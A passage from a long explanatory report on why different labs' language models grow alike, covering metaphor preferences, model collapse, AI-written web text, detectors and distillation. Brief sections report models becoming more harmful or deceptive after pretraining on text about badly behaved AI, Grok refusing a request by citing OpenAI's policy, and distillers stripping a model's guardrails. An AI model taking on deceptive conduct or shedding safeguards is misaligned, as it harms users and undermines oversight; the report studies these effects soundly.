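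SFT can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify an existing one. In another of their experiments, the model learned the implausible time metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training set, which was less than 1% of the examples. A lab that trains on a rival's answers could easily exceed that rate for a habitual phrase, although the result may not carry over to training sets with millions of examples.

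Finally, they tested base models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt simply introduced a metaphor and left it unfinished, the models gave varied answers. The answers became more uniform when the prompt listed three well-known metaphors first, and most uniform when it opened with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, the favourite images were:

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
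|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

The models come from different developers, and all three had the same favourite for only two of the five subjects, so a model that repeats itself does not necessarily agree with the others. The favourites also changed with fine-tuning and with the prompt. Llama preferred a bridge for language here but a map after fine-tuning. In a further test on time, river and thief made up 99% of answers when the prompt listed familiar metaphors, but 29% when it listed less conventional ones. Pretraining seems to leave a model with several likely answers, and the prompt or later training influences which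 one it gives most often. Labs' models could therefore still become more or less alike after pretraining, depending on which answers later training favours.

### Does the preference come from human text?

Fortier and colleagues infer that uniformity begins in pretraining, but it may not begin in human writing. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all came out more than a year and a half after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include AI-written text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more instruction-style text, though they did not analyse that data directly.

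The "Sure! Happy to help." prompt is especially hard to interpret because many chatbot replies begin that way, and a base model trained on such replies may continue in the same style, with the same metaphors. The prompts that list well-known metaphors are better evidence for a human origin, since people also write lists of clichés. The fine-tuning experiment has a related weakness, because the researchers used Claude to write the example metaphors for teaching the format.

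It would help to run the same tests on base models with older training data. Pythia, for example, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, was trained on text from 2020 or earlier. If Pythia also favoured rivers and shadows under the same prompts, that would show that human writing is enough to produce those preferences. If its answers were more varied, AI-written text might have strengthened the preferences in newer models, but the variety could also come from Pythia's smaller training set and weaker abilities.

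A controlled experiment would train the same network twice on equal amounts of web text, once on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and once on text from after it. Any difference in uniformity would come from the text, though human writing also changes over time. Researchers could also train several models on separate samples of the older text, then fine-tune each on different human-written examples. The similarity between those models would be a direct estimate of how alike labs' models would be without feedback.

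## What happens when labs train on a web that their models helped to write?

Labs' models will probably become somewhat more alike if they train on web text that the models wrote. How much more alike depends on what each lab keeps from earlier generations. If a fixed share of a lab's training data is human text that only that lab has, the gap between labs' models stabilizes. If labs keep adding generated text to an unchanging stock of human text, the gap can shrink towards zero even while the models stay accurate. Most research on this loop is about whether models get worse, not whether they become more alike.

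### One model and its own output

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and eventually of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it mainly to sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts a model writes, and the next model trains on 5,000 of those texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it. The loss is permanent if each model trains only on its predecessor's text. Rare content disappears first, and after enough generations a single answer remains. Imperfect training and networks that can't represent the data exactly also add errors.

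When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its answers become less varied, but they don't necessarily become more like another lab's. In the simplest version, with only sampling error, the chance that a model ends up always giving a particular answer equals that answer's original frequency. If two labs started from the students' answers about trees and each trained only on its own output, each lab's model would eventually name one tree every time, but on average the two models would agree as often as they did at the start. Agreement rises if both labs' methods favour the most likely answer, or if the labs share a pool of text and so lose the same rare answers.

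Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Performance on real articles fell over the generations. It fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, but they also trained those models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles. They also generated text by searching for highly likely continuations, which favours common phrasing more than ordinary sampling does.

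### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the first of those runs, each generation's text replaced everything before it. But real training sets have tended to grow, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which developers add generated text to their existing data.

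Researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The models' error in predicting held-out stories rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote them.

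A simpler model, linear regression, explains the difference. Each round of generated data contains new random noise. With replacement, the next model absorbs all of that noise on top of what its predecessor had already absorbed. If *c* is the first model's error, then after *n* rounds

error with replacement = *c* × *n*.

With accumulation, round *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the training data when it arrives. Its noise moves the model 1/*i* as far, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error:

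error with accumulation = *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The benefit does not come only from having more data. If developers discard the original data but generate a larger set each round, the error still grows without limit, though slowly:

| Error, as a multiple of the first model's | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
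| Latest generated data only, growing amount | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Original data plus all generated data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulation worked less well for one type of image generator. The generator's error kept rising slowly, and the faces it produced lost small details such as glasses.

### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

Researchers largely agree that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this collapse inevitable and recovery nearly impossible, which fits the first row of the table. Researchers disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence on both sides. In one study, test error levelled off even though developers could train on only a sample of the accumulated data. Dohmatob and colleagues, however, found that collapse persisted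 in mixtures. Adding new human data in every round may therefore be necessary, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists this as a remedy alongside keeping old data.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare a model with. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say accumulation avoids collapse because the error stops growing. Wu and colleagues define collapse by comparison with a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, the error after ten rounds of accumulation is 1.55*c*, while a lab with ten times the original amount of human data would have an error of 0.1*c*, about fifteen times lower. By Wu and colleagues' standard, these models would collapse, because they fall ever further behind models trained on natural data.

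The effect of scale is also unsettled. The 2026 review reports that larger models are more likely to amplify collapse, whereas *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the conditions for collapse in large-scale training as still under study. Collapse also has theoretical exceptions. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

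### Several labs and one web

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, model labs that collect one another's output from the web. They distinguish three types of data:

- **Public data** are human-made and available to every lab, like the human-written part of Common Crawl.
- **Private data** are human-made and available to one lab, such as its own collection of maths problems.
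- **Generated data** come from all the labs' latest models, and every lab collects them.

In each update, a share α of a lab's training weight goes to generated data, and the rest goes to its original human data. Within that remainder, β is the private share. The mix is therefore α generated, (1 − α)β private and (1 − α)(1 − β) public. (Vu and colleagues describe β in words as the public share, but their equations and experiments apply it to private data. Most of their reported results use β = 0.5, where the two readings agree.)

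Their central equation is

M_t = P_t + Q_t M_(t−1).

M_t records how strongly each lab's model in generation *t* depends on each original human dataset. Part of this dependence, P_t, comes directly from the human data a lab reuses. The rest comes from the previous generation's dependence, M_(t−1), through generated text, and Q_t determines how much is passed on. After one update, Lab A's model depends partly on Lab B's private data, even though Lab A has never seen that data. The labs' expected models are the same once each dataset influences all of them equally.

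If the training mix stays constant, M_t settles when the spectral radius of Q is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which each pass through generated text multiplies an influence, so an old influence fades when that factor is below 1. If generated examples have the same mix of features as the labs' private data, the spectral radius is below 1 for every α below 1. At α = 1, labs never return to the human data, so random error from each generation accumulates and the variance grows in proportion to the number of generations.

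When a single number can describe a behaviour, the equation reduces to Case 1 of the two-lab example, where the gap settles at 1 − α of its original size. The remaining gap comes entirely from private data, because public data move every lab in the same direction.

This loop affects facts differently from preferences. Vu and colleagues also consider datasets that follow the same relationship but cover different parts of it. If every lab's training mix covers all the parts and the convergence condition holds, the labs' average estimates approach the true relationship. A lab with no data on a topic can learn about it from text that rivals' models wrote. So some of the convergence from this loop would make models more accurate.

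### The three-model experiment

Vu and colleagues tested the theory with three copies of OPT-350m. They fine-tuned each copy on a different private dataset: science questions (SciQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) or reasoning questions (ARC). Books served as the public data. In each of 15 generations, the models completed prompts from the private datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned every model on a mix of these completions and the original data. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the reference answers better. The table gives the lowest and highest loss among the three models, with β = 0.5:

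| Question set | Start | End, α = 0 | End, α = 0.5 | End, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3.3–5.1 | 3.3–5.1 | 3.3–3.5 | 3.5–3.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.8–3.1 | 1.7–3.5 | 1.7–1.9 | 2.2–2.3 |
| Reasoning | 2.8–3.9 | 2.9–4.2 | 2.9–3.1 | 3.1–3.1 |

At α = 0.5, the models ended with nearly the same loss on every set, mainly because the weaker models on each set improved. The mathematics model's loss on science fell from 5.1 to 3.5, while its loss on mathematics stayed about the same. At α = 1, the models were also alike, but each had become worse at its own subject. In the earlier version of the paper, Vu and colleagues report that performance became similar at α = 0.5 for every β they tried.

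Two models can have the same loss and still write different answers, so the researchers also compared embeddings of the text from two one-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained on science and the other on mathematics. At α = 0.5, similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, whereas without generated data it fell to 0.70. On passages from the public books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with generated data and to 0.59 without it, so most of the increase on public text occurred even when neither model had seen the other's output.

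The gaps in loss closed by more than the 50% that Case 1 would predict for α = 0.5. The models may have been learning facts they lacked, or they may have built on their previous weights as in Case 2. The starting and final losses can't distinguish these explanations. The generated text also answered prompts from exactly the subjects the other models lacked, so it was much better targeted than ordinary web text.

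The study is also limited by its scale. Its largest models had three billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned existing models because they couldn't afford to pretrain new ones. They tested at most three models at a time. All the new data in each generation were synthetic, whereas a real web crawl also includes new human writing. The modeled labs also reuse only their initial data and discard the text they collect later, so α stays constant.

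### Who learns from whom

In that experiment, every model learned from every other. Wu and colleagues allow any pattern of exchange and ask which models collapse after many rounds. They call a source stable if it doesn't change, such as a fixed human dataset or a model that its developer no longer updates. In their theory, a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a group of models that has no link to a stable source.

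In one example, three models train only on one another's output. A fourth trains on a large amount of human data and some text from one of the three, and it collapses too. The three models' errors grow without limit, so even a small fixed share of their text eventually causes large errors in the fourth. But a model that trains only on synthetic text can be safe if that text comes from a model with access to stable data.

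A single new link can also change the outcome for every model. In another example, four models learn from a fifth that never changes. If the fifth starts to train on one of the others, the group loses its stable source and all five collapse, even though one of them still trains directly on human data.

All of today's main labs appear to use human data directly, so these results probably don't imply that their models will collapse. We also can't learn much from them about the gap between labs' models, because Wu and colleagues assume that every model has the same learning target. Under that assumption, any two models that avoid collapse would end up close to that target and so to each other.

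Differences between models can slow the loss of quality. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it equally for the next round. A single copy performed best over the first few rounds because it had the most data. Averaged over ten rounds, four copies performed best. With a larger model, OPT-350m, 16 copies performed best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text barely changed the best number of copies.

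Hodel and West suggest that a model learns more from another model's text than from its own, because its own mostly repeats what it already knows. Dividing the data complicates this explanation, since it also gives each model less poor-quality text to train on. Hodel and West checked several alternative explanations, including the amount of training data, and concluded that none fully accounted for the results.

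Hodel and West measure diversity by the number of models, regardless of how similar those models have become. After the first round, every model trains on a random part of the same pool, which probably makes them more alike. If so, sharing data protects quality but also reduces the differences between models that make sharing useful. The loop could then reinforce itself, with rare content disappearing faster as the models converge, but Hodel and West did not measure similarity between the models over time.

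### A consensus that keeps moving

Random errors in generated text tend to cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. Users might, for instance, be more likely to post a certain kind of answer. As an illustration, suppose that generated text on the web always differs from the models' average behaviour by a fixed amount *b*. Labs keep their original data at a constant share 1 − α. These data pull the average back to its starting point, so in each generation

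new shift = α × (previous shift + *b*).

The shift stops changing when it reaches α*b*/(1 − α):

| Share of generated text (α) | Gap, as % of its original size | Final shift of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.25*b* |
| 0.5 | 50 | *b* |
| 0.8 | 20 | 4*b* |
| 1 | 0 | no limit (adds *b* each generation) |

In the two-lab example, if *b* is 4 percentage points and α is 0.8, the average share of answers that end with a question eventually rises from 50% to 66%. The first generation of biased text raises it by only 3.2 points, and feedback multiplies that effect by five. A small bias can therefore have a large effect if generated text makes up most of the training data. Only about half of this 16-point shift occurs in the first three generations.

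The last row resembles Liu and Han's experiment, in which models trained on generated text alone moved a long way together. But a real bias is unlikely to stay constant. It might weaken as a habit becomes nearly universal, or reverse if people tire of the habit and edit it out.

### What accumulation does to the gap

Accumulation keeps random error bounded, but it does not stop labs from converging. Suppose the two labs keep their original data and add a common pool of generated text in every generation, each pool as large as the original data. The original data fall to a half of each lab's training set, then a third, then a quarter. Only the original data differ between the labs, so the gap between them falls to the same fractions of its starting size and continues towards zero. If each pool has the bias *b*, the consensus moves by *b*/2, then *b*/3, then *b*/4. These steps get smaller,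 but their sum grows without limit.

Four data practices lead to very different results after ten updates:

| What a lab trains on | Gap, as % of start | Shift of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 80% original data, 20% latest pool | 80 | 0.25*b* |
| 80% previous model's behaviour, 20% latest pool | 11 | 2.0*b* |
| Original data plus every pool so far | 9 | 2.0*b* |
| Latest pool only | 0 | 10*b* |

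The loop is bounded only in the first row (Case 1), and it compounds in the second (Case 2). The third row is self-reinforcing in that each generation's text stays in the training data, so the pools' share of that data rises from 50% to 91%. But the gap closes more and more slowly, because each new pool is a smaller part of a growing total. In the last row, the gap disappears after one update, apart from chance differences, and the consensus can drift.

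The third row depends on how much generated text labs add. If each pool is only a tenth as large as the original data, half of the gap remains after ten updates. If 30% of what each lab adds is its own new human text, with the same leanings as its original data, the gap eventually settles at 30% of its starting size, and the consensus settles at a shift of about 2.3*b*. If every lab adds the same new human text, the consensus settles at the same shift, but the gap closes. Public human writing can therefore limit how far models drift from people, but it can't keep labs' models different from one another.

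Labs reuse old data and add newly scraped text. This practice resembles the third row, with an unknown amount of new human writing. Vu and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover it, because they held α constant. Repeating the experiment while retaining every generation's pool would test whether the gap keeps closing.

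## How much AI-written text reaches training data, and what does it change?

About a quarter of the web pages crawlers can reach contain text that a model wrote or edited, and the share is rising. Labs generally don't publish how much of this text remains after they filter and weight their data, so outsiders don't know how strong the web loop is. It is probably still weak for a lab that also uses older crawls and other sources, but it should strengthen as recent crawls make up more of the data. Models trained on this text can pick up habits such as stock phrases and refusals, and even a rival's name.

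### How much of the web is AI-written?

In the largest measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text from the 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in the wording whether a model was involved. After correcting for the detectors' mistakes, they estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot were AI-generated or AI-edited.

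The AI-written share varies a lot across the web. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 12% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 28% on the least connected sites.

The correction matters because detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some AI text, and they flag some human text:

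share flagged = AI share × sensitivity + human share × false-positive rate.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate from pages crawled before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated sensitivity, the fraction of AI-written pages that the detector flags, from texts whose origin was known. The detector flagged about 73% of fully AI-generated English texts that were unlike its training data, but only 36% of AI texts in other languages.

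The published range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The detector caught 36% of the non-English AI test texts, which came from 2023-era models, and the researchers treat that rate as a minimum. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate for non-English pages falls from 17% to about 12%. The study used a second detector for English, but in the fitted model that detector hardly distinguished AI pages from human ones, so the result depends mostly on one detector. There is also an error in the other direction, because the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, which makes the estimate too low.

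*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, used the same detector but flagged only 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The analysis did not correct for AI text the detector missed, but this can't easily explain the whole difference. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have to catch only 28% of AI pages for a true share of 33% to show up as 10%. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages. We should therefore treat the AI-written share of English pages as somewhere between a tenth and a third.

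Estimates for new pages are higher, because most of the web is old. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew sample carried a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. Among dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 35%. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found about 35% in a sample of English websites that were new in mid-2025. The highest figure is from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, a firm that works on search rankings. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists, and classed about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-generated.

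| What the study counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| All crawlable pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| English-only pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 33% |
| English pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 35% |
| New English websites (Dolezal and colleagues) | mid-2025 | 35% |
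| New English articles and lists (Graphite) | early 2026 | 50% |

All of these studies leave out much of social media, because crawlers can't reach pages behind a login and detectors are unreliable on short posts. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated.

### From a web page to a training batch

A share of pages is not a share of training data. A page has to pass through several steps before a model learns from it, and each step can change the proportion of AI text. For any filter, the change depends only on how much of each kind of text it keeps:

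ratio of AI to human text after = ratio before × (share of AI text kept ÷ share of human text kept).

Suppose 24% of the text is AI-written. A filter that keeps 20% of the AI text and 10% of the human text raises the AI share to 39%. If the two rates are swapped, the share falls to 14%.

**Crawling.** Some sites, such as newspapers that sell their articles, ask crawlers to stay away or require a login. If human writing makes up a larger share of these sites than of the rest of the web, the crawl will contain a larger share of AI text than the web does.

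The age of the crawl matters more. Labs can also use old snapshots, which have almost no AI text. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply an average AI share of only about 6% across all the snapshots since 2019. A lab that used them all equally would therefore get a quarter of the AI share it would get from the latest snapshot alone.

Labs deduplicate their training data by removing copies of the same text, which partly reverses this advantage. A human-written page from 2018 may appear in dozens of snapshots and an AI-written page from this summer in one or two, but after deduplication each counts once. Models can also rewrite the same article in many wordings, and a program that looks for matching text may keep them all. But if a site fills thousands of pages from one AI-written template, deduplication should remove most of them.

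**Quality filtering.** Simple rules remove pages with garbled text, too much repetition or too many symbols. Model prose rarely has these faults, so such rules probably favour it. Many labs also use a classifier that scores each page. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl, its developers asked a Llama 3 model to rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept less than a tenth of the text. An explanatory article by a chatbot, with clear headings and definitions, could score well. But the classifier may also favour pages from universities, where AI text is rare. Filtering could therefore raise or lower the share of AI text, and we would need to compare the share before and after to know.

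**Weighting.** Finally, the lab decides how often to use each source. It may repeat an encyclopedia several times and use only a sample of the general web. The network then trains on small groups of texts, called batches, drawn in these proportions, and adjusts its parameters after each batch.

For a rough estimate, we can use invented but plausible numbers. If general web text makes up half of a lab's pretraining data and 15% of that text is AI-written, then 7.5% of the pretraining data is AI text from the web. Using 7.5% as *a* in the two-lab example would leave the gap at 92.5% of its original size in Case 1, where labs return to their original data. In Case 2, where each lab builds on its previous model's behaviour, the gap would fall to 46% of its original size after ten generations.

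Even 7.5% may be too high as a measure of AI's influence, because a person may have written most of an AI-edited page. That share may also be small compared with the synthetic text that some labs, such as the K2 Team, deliberately add to their training data.

### Can labs filter out AI text?

Labs could use detectors themselves. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. In each of nine rounds, they mixed Wikipedia text with text from the previous model and fine-tuned the original model on the mixture. They used a detector to weight each text according to how likely it was to be human-written, then sampled training examples by those weights rather than removing texts outright.

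The models got worse at predicting real articles without the detector, but not with it. When the pool was half human text, the detector lowered the final GPT-2 model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 4% to 26%, depending on how the models generated their text. For SmolLM2, the reduction was only 1.5% to 2.5%. The weighted method did better than a perfect filter that removed every AI text, but it drew more training examples, which may account for part of the advantage.

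The experiment differs greatly from pretraining on the web. Its models had 117 million and 360 million parameters, and all the synthetic text came from the model under test. The detector's accuracy also fell from 95% to 86% when Drayson and colleagues tested it on new topics and on text from GPT-4, a model it had not been trained to detect.

The error rates from Visokay and colleagues better indicate how a filter would perform on real pages. If a lab removed every English-only page that their main detector flagged, the AI share would fall from 33% to about 12%. Among pages in other languages, it would fall only from 17% to about 12%, even with no false positives. The filter would also delete more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language, a serious loss for a lab that wants its model to work in many countries.

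This kind of filter may also improve the quality of models more than it reduces the similarity between them. Detectors recognise AI text by its wording, so they miss the AI text that sounds most human. If a user edits a page to remove the usual phrases, it can still contain the model's choice of examples and advice. Labs that filtered this way might keep their models' phrasing distinct while the content of the models' output continued to converge. Drayson and colleagues did not test this, since they trained one model at a time and compared its output with human text, not with another model's.

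### Phrases, tone and refusals

Recognisable features of AI writing have become more common on the web. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. The frequency of a set of words typical of AI text, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and that of sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

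These habits spread at different times. Most of the rise in the favoured words came by the second half of 2023, and their use has since levelled off. Em dashes hardly increased until 2025, then doubled. The common pool therefore changes as new models come out. Some of the increase may also come from people who have picked up the phrases from chatbots, and filtering with a detector can't remove that part.

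Dolezal and colleagues tested six hypotheses about the broader effects of AI text, and only two held up, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The range of meanings on new websites narrowed, and the tone became more positive. Feedback can multiply a consistent bias such as this push towards a positive tone.

Refusals can spread in the same way. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok declined a user's request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had picked some of it up by accident. If his account is right, one of OpenAI's refusal rules entered a competitor's model without anyone intending it.

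### When a model names a rival as its maker

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. Many people took this as a sign of distillation, but training on crawled web pages can produce the same mistake. A lab that trains on ChatGPT's answers may include some in which ChatGPT gives its name, and a lab that only crawls the web will collect the same sentences from pages where users posted their conversations. The crawl will also include human-written articles in which "ChatGPT" is by far the most common name for an AI assistant, so a model that hasn't reliably learned its own name may give that one as the most likely answer.

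A model calling itself by a rival's name is evidence of distillation only to the extent that distilled models make this mistake more often than others. If 60% of distilled models and 40% of web-trained models made it, seeing it would multiply the odds of distillation by only 1.5. We have no good estimate of either figure. A correct name is also weak evidence against distillation, since a lab can delete every mention of the rival from its training data or teach the model its proper name during fine-tuning.

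Testing the base model before any fine-tuning would help, because if it already gives the rival's name, the habit came from pretraining. But labs also put synthetic text into pretraining on purpose, so researchers would also need records of where the text came from. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same network with and without the web pages that contain chatbot conversations.

### Do descriptions of AI change how models behave?

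The web also contains a lot of writing about AI, from news reports to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, then measured how often the models chose harmful or deceptive actions in test questions.

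Adding text about badly behaved AI to the training data made the models choose bad actions more often, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training made these differences smaller but did not remove them. The added documents were synthetic and written for the experiment, so ordinary web text, which is more mixed, may have weaker effects.

The result matters for similarity because every lab that crawls the web collects much the same descriptions of AI. These descriptions are a shared cause when people write them, and they become part of a feedback loop when models write them or when people write about current models and later models learn from the reports. For example, an article about how chatbots flatter their users could teach the next generation that chatbots normally do so. Tice and colleagues' experiment shows that such text can change a model's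 behaviour, but it did not compare different labs' models, so it does not show that the text makes them more alike.

### Is the share in training rising?

The share of AI text on the web as a whole has grown faster since 2025. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues. Bestvater and colleagues found that the share on .com sites rose from 5.5% in early 2025 to 9.4% in 2026.

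The AI share of all web pages can keep rising while the AI share of new pages stays flat, because new pages replace older ones that people wrote. Graphite's finding that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025 therefore does not necessarily rule out a rising total. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report that estimated the AI share of online content would reach 90% by 2026.

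The faster rise in the total is harder to explain. Suppose new pages replace 17% of the web each year and the whole web follows Graphite's figures, with AI writing about a third of new pages in the first period and half in the second. The total would then grow by about 4.7 points a year at first and 5.5 later, well short of 8.1. AI text may have spread beyond articles to shop pages and small business sites, which would fit the rapid growth on the least connected sites. Owners may also be using AI to rewrite existing pages. Or the detector may have become better at catching newer models' text, which Visokay and colleagues can't fully separate from a real increase.

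None of these studies measures training data. Labs could respond to the growth by relying more on old snapshots, licensed text or their own synthetic data, and the share of training data that is AI-written web text could then fall. If they keep adding each new snapshot to the old ones, that share will rise for years even if the AI-written share of the web stays at 24%. The average across all snapshots since 2019 would go from about 6% now to about 13% in five years. In that case the loop would reinforce itself for a time, as it does when labs keep every earlier pool.

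Developers who publish their training data could settle whether the share of AI-written text is rising in their own models' data by running the same detector on the data for each successive generation. They would need to compare the data after filtering and weighting, because a rising share on the web may not mean a rising share in the training data of a lab that discards most of what it crawls.

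## Does distillation compound or only copy?

Distillation brings a student model closer to its teacher, and how close it eventually gets depends on what the student's lab keeps between generations. The gap levels off if the lab starts each generation from its own data and adds new answers from the teacher, but keeps shrinking if the lab builds on a model it has already distilled from the teacher. Labs train on rivals' output, sometimes openly, but outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training that output makes up. Distillation alone can't bring the leading models closer together, because a teacher doesn't change when a rival copies it.

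### What a student can learn from its teacher

Unlike a lab that only crawls the web, a lab that distils a model chooses the teacher and the questions. It can also collect more than the teacher's finished answers.

**Probabilities.** A lab with full access to the teacher can train the student to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word or word fragment, usually by minimising

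mismatch = Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a fragment, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over every fragment. The mismatch is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose that a teacher asked for a tree says "oak" 80% of the time, "maple" 15% and "pine" 5%. The student can learn all three figures from a single prompt.

Customers of a rival's model usually see only the text of its answers. A student trained on those answers with SFT has to infer the model's probabilities from samples and can miss rare answers, as in model collapse. After ten answers to the question about trees, there is a 60% chance that "pine" hasn't come up. Training on answers also transfers phrasing and layout, as the K2 Team found with "Good luck!".

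A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. It can include the steps the teacher took, the approaches it gave up and the way it checked the result, so the student can learn a method as well as a solution. Traces are the main target in the cases described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models. Anthropic says the gains from copied reasoning can extend to tasks that the traces don't cover.

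A teacher model can also supply judgements and tasks. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu used Claude to score its models' outputs and filter training data, and Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. A student trained this way could learn the teacher's standards for a good answer, or its assumptions about what a normal request looks like.

But copied text doesn't always make the student behave like the teacher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe rewrites of politically sensitive questions. Training on those rewrites could make DeepSeek's model less like Claude on politics. White House official Michael Kratsios has warned that distillers can remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S.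 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Two labs' models could therefore become more alike in how they write code but less alike in what they refuse to do.

### Why labs copy

Distillation is attractive because a lab can pay once for an expensive answer to a difficult question and then use it to train any number of models. A former Alibaba engineer gave this explanation to Reuters, whose investigation appears in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

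This is hard to compare with the cost of developing a model independently, because labs rarely publish full costs. The best-known figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for one training run. Three US security agencies say this figure leaves out the cost of data from distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic gave US lawmakers a figure for the whole industry, saying that copying turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment and research into a subsidy for competitors.

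*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes the letter and describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to Claude at discounts of up to 70% to 90%. If an average exchange cost 10 cents at official prices, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months would cost about $15 million, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.5 million at those discounts. Long coding tasks could cost many times more.

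Price competition penalises a lab that doesn't copy when its rivals do. Suppose two labs each have 10 million customers, and independent development costs $100 million while copying costs $20 million. The independent lab needs $10 per customer to recover its costs, while the copier needs $2. If the copier charges $5, the independent lab can keep its price and lose customers, or match the price and fall $50 million short. The independent lab may also release its model later than its rivals. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* reports that Chinese firms have released models that rival American ones on some measures after as little as a few weeks.

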